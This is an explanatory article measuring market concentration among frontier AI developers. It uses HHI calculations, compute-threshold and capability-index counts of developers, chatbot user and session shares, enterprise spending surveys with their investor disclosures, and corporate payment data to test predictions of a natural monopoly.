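# Measuring market concentration among frontier AI developers

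## What was predicted and how concentration is measured

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build such models, and they sell them in two main markets. Consumers use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, either for free or for a monthly fee. Businesses use the same models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to a model and receive text back. They pay by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. Economists call a market concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. Since 2023, some economists have predicted that the market for the most capable models will end up concentrated.

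Companies in these markets can be developers, hosts or resellers, and some are more than one. Developers train models. Hosts run models on their servers for paying customers. A host can be the developer itself or a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that also sells access to other firms' models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so any firm with the hardware can host it, and the developer may earn nothing from its use. Resellers buy access to models and build them into their own products, or offer several developers' models under one subscription.

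### The case for natural monopoly

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in September 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than two. Their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, appeared when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. Vipra was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia.

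The argument starts from costs. A developer pays for computing power, data and researchers before it sells anything, but each answer then costs little to produce. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million. In a hypothetical example, training a model costs $1 billion and serving it costs $2 per million tokens.

| Tokens sold | Training cost per million tokens | Serving cost per million tokens | Average cost per million tokens |
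|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | $10.00 | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| 1,000 trillion | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 10,000 trillion | $0.10 | $2.00 | $2.10 |

A firm that sells 1,000 trillion tokens breaks even at $3. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the customers must charge $12. If two firms split the 1,000 trillion evenly, each has an average cost of $4, because customers must pay for two training runs. On cost alone, a single producer would be most efficient, as Vipra and Korinek concede. The problem is that it would have power over prices.

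General-purpose models add economies of scope. One model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, so a developer can spread its training costs over many industries. Chips, proprietary data and experienced researchers are also scarce, and the first firms to enter already hold much of each. These advantages apply at the frontier. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind it, where models are smaller and know-how is more widespread, so the existence of many cheap, weaker models is not evidence against their prediction.

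### Fierce competition now, concentration later

Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a different market in *Concentrating Intelligence*, which *Economic Policy* published in 2025. They counted 16 labs whose models beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers. The scores at the top were so close that the first-ranked model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers said that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

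They still expected concentration, and a price war like this is one reason to expect it. In the example above, the price settles at $2, which is too low for anyone ever to recover the $1 billion. Investors can carry such losses for years, but not forever. Korinek and Vipra point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many firms entered and lost money until a shake-out left one or a few, which then earned monopoly profits. A market tips in this way when having more customers makes a firm's product cheaper or better, which attracts still more customers.

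The strength of the comparison with platforms depends on what gives the leading developer its advantage. Network effects, which drove much of the concentration in social media, are weak here because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Conversations with users supply training data, but they are not the main source of better models. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that learning from data can even favour the laggard if each extra batch helps less than the last. Habit matters more, since people tend to stay with the chatbot they know.

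Economies of scale are at least as strong as they were for platforms, and the fixed cost keeps growing. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. As the fixed cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, but the market is growing too. If the training cost in the example rises to $10 billion, the average cost for the firm with 1,000 trillion tokens rises from $3 to $12 per million tokens. If its sales also grow tenfold, the average returns to $3. Korinek and Vipra called it unclear whether costs or expected revenues would grow faster, and much of the prediction depends on which does.

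They also describe a feedback loop that platforms never had. AI models help write the code for the next AI models, so the lab with the best internal model may improve fastest and extend its lead, as long as further progress does not get harder too quickly. This mechanism is the most likely to make a small lead permanent, and it could do so even in a market that had looked competitive.

Vertical integration, in which one company combines successive stages of production, can also concentrate a market. A model developer can integrate upstream, into chips, cloud computing and data, or downstream, into the products through which people use the model. Microsoft was at the time OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while also developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use that position to strangle OpenAI. Downstream, a company that owns an office suite can put its own model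 in front of every user. In 2023 Microsoft charged $30 per user per month for its office assistant and Google planned to charge the same, which Vipra and Korinek read as a possible sign of a coming duopoly. Integration can also lower prices, because an integrated company adds one markup instead of two companies each adding their own. But it can concentrate a market even if training costs stop rising, because an integrated company can win without having the best or cheapest model.

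### Four claims to check

The two papers deal mostly in tendencies and risks. To set them against data, it helps to restate them as claims that could turn out false:

1. As training costs rise, fewer developers stay at the frontier.
2. Sales gather in one or two firms.
3. The firm in the lead keeps its lead.
4. Prices stop falling, or the margin between price and cost widens.

Korinek and Vipra attach no date to any of these predictions. They give dates only for costs, reporting forecasts that training spending would keep growing for at least another three to five years and noting that simple extrapolation leads to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. Without a date, the forecast of concentration is hard to refute, because a year of lively competition doesn't rule out concentration later.

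In the bolder 2023 version, Vipra and Korinek thought it likely that we would "continue to see a concentrated market for the most advanced models". They later wrote that the technological lead behind that expectation had disappeared within fourteen months, although OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue. Technological leads and market shares can therefore change separately, so a count of capable developers is no substitute for sales data.

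Data can show whether the market is moving in the predicted direction even where the forecast has no deadline. If training costs multiply and the number of frontier developers does not fall, either demand has grown fast enough to support them all or investors are still covering the losses. The fourth claim, Vipra and Korinek's warning about predatory pricing, needs the most care. In predatory pricing, a firm sells below cost to drive out rivals and raises its prices once they have gone. Prices fall in the first phase of that strategy, as they also would in a healthy market. Margins would help to distinguish the two, but calculating them requires cost figures that developers rarely publish.

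### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the four-firm share, the combined market share of the four largest firms. In an invented market where five firms have 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of sales, the four-firm share is 95 percent. This measure doesn't show how sales are divided among the top four. A market split 25, 25, 25, 20 and 5, which no firm dominates, also has a four-firm share of 95 percent.

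The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) reflects the difference. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so large firms count for more than their share of the market. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives a range from near zero for a market of many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The market with a 50% leader scores 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 3,250, and the more even one scores 2,300. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. It is 3.1 for the market with the 50% leader and 4.3 for the other.

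Small firms barely affect the HHI, since a firm with 2% of sales adds only 4 points. Deciding what counts as one firm affects it much more. Korinek and Vipra put OpenAI's share of spending on generative AI at 39% and Microsoft's at 30% for the end of 2023, but Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The two contribute 2,421 points to the HHI if they are counted as separate sellers, and 4,761 if their combined 69% is counted as one developer's technology.

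A developer's market share also depends on which total it is measured against, such as spending or tokens. In their 2010 merger guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two US agencies that review mergers, normally measured shares by revenue. They made an exception for cases where a cheap product can replace an expensive one, because the cheap product may compete strongly while earning little. For example, an open-weight model sold at a tenth of the usual price can have a large share of tokens but a tiny share of spending.

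The same 2010 guidelines called a market "highly concentrated" above an HHI of 2,500. In December 2023 the agencies lowered this threshold to 1,800, the figure they had used from 1982 until 2010, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. This raised the effective number of firms at the threshold from 4 to about 5.6. The invented market with an HHI of 2,300 is moderately concentrated by the 2010 standard but highly concentrated by the 2023 one. Five equal firms have an HHI of 2,000, the lowest possible with five sellers, so any market with five or fewer sellers is above the current threshold.

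The 1,800 threshold still appears to apply in late 2026. On 18 February 2025, the leaders of both agencies under the Trump administration confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, according to JD Supra's *Here to Stay?*. In January 2026, an FTC lawyer said the guidelines were helping the agency assess mergers involving AI, according to *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026). The overview of US merger enforcement from July to September in McDermott Will & Schulte's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* (2026) mentions no replacement, which is weaker evidence that the guidelines still apply.

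These thresholds are for judging mergers. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, though the companies can rebut this presumption. The increase equals twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a firm with 20% that buys one with 5% adds 200 points. Outside a merger, an HHI above 1,800 triggers no presumption, and applying the threshold to chatbots or APIs only uses it as a benchmark.

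### Why a high HHI does not prove market power

Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing so many customers that the increase becomes unprofitable. A high HHI makes market power more likely but does not prove it. The Department of Justice and the FTC wrote in 2010 that even a highly concentrated market "can be very competitive" if shares swing widely over short periods as firms introduce better offers. They gave concentration more weight where shares had stayed stable, especially where a firm had raised its prices relative to its rivals' and kept its customers. The agencies have since withdrawn those guidelines, but this reasoning does not depend on which HHI threshold they use. Courts can take a similar view. When the FTC challenged a merger of the two largest suppliers of outsourced hydrophilic coatings, the judge found market shares insufficient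 without concrete evidence of likely harm, according to Mondaq's *New HSR Rules Survive for Now Following a Texas Ruling Vacating Them*.

The HHI doesn't measure contestability, which is whether rivals can enter and customers can switch. A firm with 80% of sales has to price carefully if its customers can leave within a week. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026, treats contestability over time as the critical issue. It finds that the market for models has been dynamic so far but predicts that the structural risks will grow.

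Ease of entry and ease of switching need to be assessed separately. Open-weight models make it easy to start hosting models, but they do little to help a firm train its own frontier model, which takes chips, researchers and money. Switching may be simple for a business whose software can send the same request to another developer's API, but slow for one that has adapted a particular model to its own data. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek thought it unclear how easily businesses built on one developer's API could move if prices rose. Many customers multihome, meaning they use several providers at once, so they can easily shift work between them. Korinek and Vipra point out that flat monthly fees discourage consumers from doing this, because a second subscription costs as much as the first even for someone who would seldom use it.

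## Counting the developers at the frontier

One can test the prediction that fewer developers stay at the frontier as training costs rise by counting them, but the result depends on where one draws the line. Many counts use a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks.

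### Developers above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes a list of models above this line. Its researchers find them by checking new releases from developers with enough hardware, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models. On the leaderboards, they look for any model that scores at least as well as the weakest one they know to be above the line.

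Developers rarely publish their training compute, so researchers usually have to estimate it. If a developer discloses a model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, researchers can multiply the two by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the hardware details are public instead, researchers multiply the number of chips by each chip's effective speed and the length of the training run.

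When neither is public, they estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute they know, then find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. They take the median across benchmarks. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus is on the list at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is too high by the average factor, the true figure could be about 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

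The list reflects mid-2025 and has 33 models, plus 22 that the researchers thought were below the line but could not rule out. The 33 come from 12 developers, and the number falls quickly as the line rises:

| Training compute of at least | Developers | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 12 | Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu |
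| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 | Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu |
| 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP (a tenth of the largest run) | 5 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | Anthropic, xAI |

Only xAI's place in the last row is secure, thanks to Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Anthropic is there because of a speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, which could have used as little as 5 × 10^25. OpenAI and Google may belong there too, since the list has no figure for models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of the 33 models, and none of the 19 has an estimate that Epoch AI rates as high-precision. Several of them are on the list partly because their developer has a lot of hardware, so the list is more likely to miss a little-known developer than a famous one.

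A later table from Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is also speculative, but it would make Alibaba the thirteenth developer. The table has no compute estimates for leading models of 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Why a fixed threshold fills up

This kind of count can never fall, because a model stays on the list even after its developer stops competing at the frontier. The threshold also gets easier to cross. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest run grows tenfold in 17 months, and within three years a record-setting run is a hundredth the size of the largest.

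DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero exceeded 10^23 FLOP of training compute in 2017. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports 81 known models above that threshold by the end of March 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 a year later.

The number of models above the higher compute thresholds should grow in the same way. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% intervals). They project the world's total AI compute, subtract the share used for serving customers and running experiments, and divide the rest among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI instead starts from spending on the largest training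 run. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

Growth like this can happen even when the frontier is highly concentrated. In Epoch AI's most conservative scenario, spending stalls and only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs, which is close to what Korinek and Vipra feared. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP still rises from about 10 in 2027 to 61 in 2030.

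A threshold that moves with the largest run avoids this problem. Kumar and Manning also count the models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and expect a median of 14 to 16 new ones each year from 2025 to 2028. But they largely assume this stability, because their model draws the largest run's share of all training compute from the same range, 5% to 50%, every year. As they point out, that share is a measure of concentration. At most two developers can train at the largest scale if the share is 50%, compared with up to 20 if it is 5%.

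Their counts for past years are better evidence. There were 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The decline after 2021 fits the prediction, but three years are too few to establish a trend, and one developer may have developed several of the models.

### Developers near the top in capability

Compute is only an input, and some developers get much more capability from it than others. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and that GPT-5, released a month later, used 6.6 × 10^25. If these speculative estimates are right, GPT-5 was more capable than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, also scored above Grok 4. Its estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is just below the 10^25 threshold, so a count based on compute would leave it out.

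The OECD counts developers by what they offer. It found 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, while the number of models rose from 22 to 453. These figures include both strong and weak models. A narrower count of only the developers on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years.

A model is on that frontier if no model of equal or better quality costs less. Suppose the best model scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, and the cheapest scores 30 and costs $0.20. Both are on the frontier. A model that scores 50 and costs $12 is not, although it is more capable than the cheapest one. Each of the 8 developers therefore has the cheapest model at some level of quality, though that level may be low. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

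To count by capability alone, one can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On its scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 7 points corresponds to about six months. Among models released by 2 August 2026, these were the highest scores of the ten leading developers:

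| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9 |
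| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 11 |

Two developers were within three months of the top, four within six months and ten within a year. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, so the best open-weight model was about four months behind the top. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cyber capabilities, where it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

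These counts are sensitive to the cut-off. Four developers are within 7 points of the top, but eight are within 9 points, and most of the scores are uncertain by two or three points either way. The date matters as well. The same table gives these numbers of developers for earlier days:

| Distance from the top score | 2 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.5 points (3 months) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
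| Up to 7 points (6 months) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Up to 14 points (12 months) | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The number of developers within three months of the top halved between 2 August 2025 and 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. Comparing 2 August 2025 with 2 August 2026 also shows a halving, but the drop came in those first five days. Over the following year, the group closest to the top hardly changed in size, and the wider group grew from seven to ten. This is weak evidence against the prediction that developers drop out, though a year is a short time and the index doesn't cover every developer (ByteDance, for example, had no score).

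The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, shows similar results at the top. In results that the newsletter The Code reproduced in September 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 53. Meta came third with 48, and no other developer scored above 47. Google's position in the August table is partly due to the age of its best model, which was then more than five months old. Google has since released several Gemini 4 models. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second.

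The scores also bear on the claim that the leading firm stays ahead. GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months, as Epoch AI points out. But the model that overtakes the leader often comes from the same company. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, OpenAI had the top score for all but about six weeks. Google held it twice, for 16 days and for 23. OpenAI's lead was persistent but seldom large, because its margins were often within the uncertainty of the index.

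All of these counts can omit models that developers withhold from general release. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, announced in May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score. Rahman and colleagues warn that some developers may not announce a model at all. If the leaders withhold more than their followers do, the real capability gap is larger than the public one. The OECD adds that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance.

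### Counts without weights

A count gives a developer with a billion users the same weight as one with a thousand. An HHI calculated from counts can therefore be very misleading, as Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) show in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched the web for news about 36 model developers, used a language model to extract business relationships from over 13,000 documents, and treated each company's share of these relationships as its market share. For relationships that involve AI models, the HHI is 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 360 on the usual scale. A market of about 28 equal-sized firms would have the same HHI, whereas US agencies start to call a market highly concentrated at the equivalent of 5.6 firms.

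The calculation gives a small pilot project the same weight as a contract worth billions. Its 1,204 companies also include customers, which may not sell any models. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would give a higher figure.

They also conclude that concentration in the whole network is rising, which their measures only partly support. The share of relationships held by the top 10% of companies has grown, and so has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. But they report that the effective number of firms has also risen, which means a lower HHI. Many small newcomers can produce this combination, because they make a network more unequal without giving the largest companies a bigger share.

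### Who has the computing power

The number of developers that can stay at the frontier depends partly on how many can get enough chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Chip ownership doesn't show how much computing power each lab uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they need from cloud companies, some of which also develop competing models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each lab used at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 0.6 million. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders can't see how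 much of each parent company's hardware goes to its lab.

No single lab dominates, but the computing power a lab needs to keep up is growing fast. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. SpaceXAI, which ranked fifth at the end of 2025, had more than OpenAI had a year earlier. Anthropic's computing costs rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in July to September 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

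Epoch AI found that the leading labs do not use most of the world's AI compute, so there is still hardware for others to rent. The owners of that hardware decide who gets it, and they can have reasons to supply a rival. SpaceX, for example, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

More computing power does not guarantee a better model, either. In the August 2026 scores, Moonshot and Alibaba were ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. The two Chinese companies' computing power is unclear, because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only US developers.

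## Market shares from surveys, traffic and revenue

Outsiders estimate AI developers' market shares from app and web traffic, surveys of business customers, payment records and company accounts.

### Chatbots: users and visits

Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market at 46.4%, based on monthly users. The marketing firm Graphite estimated it at more than 81% the same year by counting sessions, or visits to a chatbot's website or app, in data from the traffic analysts Similarweb.

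| | Sensor Tower, May 2026 | Graphite, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Monthly users | Web and app sessions |
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | over 81% |
| Gemini | 27.7% | under 10% |
| Claude | 10.3% | under 10% |
| HHI | 3,030 to 3,100 | 6,630 to 6,740 |
| Effective number of firms | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The HHI values are ranges because neither firm's published figures cover every service. In Sensor Tower's data, the remaining 15.6% belongs to assistants with less than 5% each, so together they can add at most about 75 points to the HHI.

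Sensor Tower counts a person who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop only once, according to Digital Applied (2026), but it seems to count a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini once for each. *ChatGPT's market share goes below 50% for the first time* (Sunil, 2026) reports 1.1 billion users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by that assistant's market share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which is most likely the sum of all the assistants' users rather than the number of different people.

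ChatGPT's share fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 52.8% a year later and 46.4% in May 2026, the month its app first reached a billion monthly users. ChatGPT's share falls when one of its users also takes up Gemini, even if that person uses ChatGPT as much as before. Still, concentration has clearly declined by this measure. In December 2024, ChatGPT's share alone contributed 4,264 points to the HHI, over 1,000 more than the whole market's score in May 2026.

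The user numbers are estimates. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported 750 million monthly Gemini users in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That is 13% more than Sensor Tower's figure for three months later, and using it instead would raise Gemini's share to about 30%.

Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions across six services in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The other five are Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek, so the total omits Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot. But the omission can't explain much of the gap between the two estimates. For ChatGPT's share of sessions to fall to 46.4%, the missing services would need about 56 billion sessions a month, almost as many as ChatGPT.

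Most of the gap probably comes from how often people use each chatbot. Combining the two sources gives about 56 sessions a month per ChatGPT user and fewer than 12 per Gemini user. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different months and methods, and traffic data may miss people who use Gemini inside Google's other products. But it suggests that many Gemini users use it only occasionally. Counting users therefore understates ChatGPT's lead in usage.

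Neither estimate measures sales. Most people use chatbots for free. Even for Claude, which stands out for its paying customers, Sunil estimates that 13% of users have a subscription.

### Business customers: Menlo's surveys

The most widely quoted shares for business use come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic through several funding rounds (TechBriefly, 2025). Menlo discloses the stake in its publications, but its surveys rank Anthropic first, so their methods deserve a close look.

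| Survey | Respondents | What the shares measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June to 10 July 2025 | 150 technical leaders at enterprises and startups | Production use | 25% | 32% | 20% | 2,131 to 2,300 |
| 7 to 25 November 2025 | 495 decision-makers at US enterprises | Estimated API spending | 27% | 40% | 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| 8 to 26 September 2026 | Nearly 400 decision-makers at US enterprises | Estimated API spending | 31% | 55% | 9% | 4,067 to 4,092 |

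The lower end of each HHI range counts only the developers whose shares Menlo reports. In mid-2025, these also included Meta with 9% and DeepSeek with 1%. The upper end assumes that a single firm holds the rest of the market.

In the first survey, Menlo Ventures (2025) asked respondents what share of their AI workloads ran on each model and weighted the answers by the size of each application, which gave shares of use, "not spend". The November survey, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), asked a similar question but converted the answers into approximate dollars, using published company financials as a check. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) also gives shares of API spending. A Chinese news article, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026), gives details of the 2026 report's sample.

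Measuring shares by spending instead of use raises the HHI even if the market hasn't changed, because open-weight models are cheap. In September 2026 they had 19% of use but 4% of spending. If all the closed developers charged the same average price, the September shares measured by use would give an HHI of roughly 2,900 to 3,260, at least 800 points below the figure for spending. The gap was smaller in 2025, when open-weight models had 11% of use and 6% of spending, but the change of measure probably accounts for part of the rise between that year's two surveys. It cannot account for the rise since November 2025, because both of the later surveys measure spending.

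For 2023, Menlo put OpenAI at 50%, Anthropic at 12% and Google at 7%, which gives an HHI of at least 2,693. In 2024 OpenAI fell to 34% and Anthropic rose to 24%, according to the Menlo report that Willison (2024) quotes. Taken at face value, the series shows concentration falling as OpenAI lost its early lead, then rising well past its old level as Anthropic took the lead. But Menlo starts both its usage and spending series from the same 50% figure for 2023, so comparisons with the early years are only rough.

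The market leader changed even though only 11% of respondents in mid-2025 had switched vendors in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had changed nothing. Shares can move quickly without much switching when a market grows this fast. Menlo estimated that spending on model APIs had risen from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about half a year, so more than half of the spending was new. Much of it went to coding, where Menlo estimated Anthropic's share at 42% and OpenAI's at 21%. Google's API sales may have grown even as its share fell from 21% to 9%. Businesses' total spending on deploying AI grew 5.4-fold between the last two reports, and if API spending grew at that rate, Google's API sales more than doubled.

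These results support the prediction that sales would become more concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 86% of API spending in September 2026, up from 67% ten months earlier. But the firm that led in 2023 lost its lead, which contradicts another part of the prediction.

### Different questions, different leaders

Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, found a different leader. In January 2026, its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Menlo had put OpenAI's share at 27% two months earlier. Wang and colleagues disclose that "we are investors in OpenAI". Each firm therefore holds a stake in the lab that its survey ranks first.

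That doesn't mean that either firm manipulated its results. For Andreessen Horowitz, Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They left out AI coding startups, which are among the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, and many large companies had adopted OpenAI's models early and kept them. Menlo's mid-2025 survey included startups, but its November survey covered only enterprises and still put Anthropic well ahead, so the choice of companies explains at most part of the difference. According to the Andreessen Horowitz survey's disclosures, its respondents came from an expert network's database, and they were not a random sample.

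The two surveys differ much less on concentration than on which firm is dominant, and both indicate a highly concentrated market. OpenAI's 56% share alone contributes 3,136 points to the HHI, compared with 2,770 to 2,914 for the whole market in Menlo's November survey. The executives expected OpenAI to receive 53% of their spending in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to The Decoder. Those shares give an HHI of at least 3,457.

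Other surveys put still other companies first:

- In August 2026, 33% of the enterprises that named a primary platform for building AI agents chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's, according to Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*.
- A month later, 68% of enterprises used Google Cloud or Gemini for AI in production and 41% used OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026).
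- Microsoft Copilot had the widest adoption among large enterprises in July 2026, according to Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a survey of 3,003 US business decision-makers.

Google's 68% includes companies that rent its cloud but may not use its models, and Microsoft's Copilot has long run on OpenAI's models. These figures show which sellers businesses deal with, and those sellers are often not the models' developers.

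### Payment records

Payment data don't depend on what respondents remember or choose to report. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks payments by more than 85,000 US businesses. A business counts as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product or service (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

In October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). In total, 56.8% paid for some AI product. The rates for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to far more than that because many businesses pay both, so they are not market shares and one can't calculate an HHI from them. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) mistakenly presents the rates for May, when Anthropic took the lead with 41% to OpenAI's 39%, as market shares.

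Adoption is also a poor measure of sales, because a business that pays for one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median business spends about $16 per employee per month on AI, while the median business in the top 1% spends $10,200. SpaceXAI's adoption rate rose by 2.2 percentage points in a single month, which shows that a newcomer can win customers quickly, though those customers may be small.

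Such skewed spending also makes the surveys less reliable. If spending is similarly skewed among the enterprises Menlo contacts, a sample of 400 contains about four of the companies that provide most of the revenue. One more or one fewer could shift the estimated shares by many points. Menlo reduces this risk by checking against company financials, but the result then also depends on how well outsiders know those financials.

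Ramp's data can also undercount Anthropic and Google. A business that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud pays Amazon, so its payment may not show up as a purchase from Anthropic. Similarly, a business that gets Gemini as part of a larger Google contract may not show up as a Gemini customer.

### What revenue adds

Revenue is in principle the best measure of sales because it covers every customer instead of a sample and gives large buyers their full weight. Until recently, revenue figures were hard to get. As late as August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed financial figures, which left analysts to rely on data such as Ramp's (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*).

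Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made its quarterly revenue public, while OpenAI's figures still come from its own statements and press reports. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended listing documents show growth in dollar terms stalling in the third quarter. Ramp's independent data also points to a slowdown, with spending by the heaviest spenders peaking in July. Menlo's September survey could not have revealed this because it compares Anthropic with its rivals a year apart.

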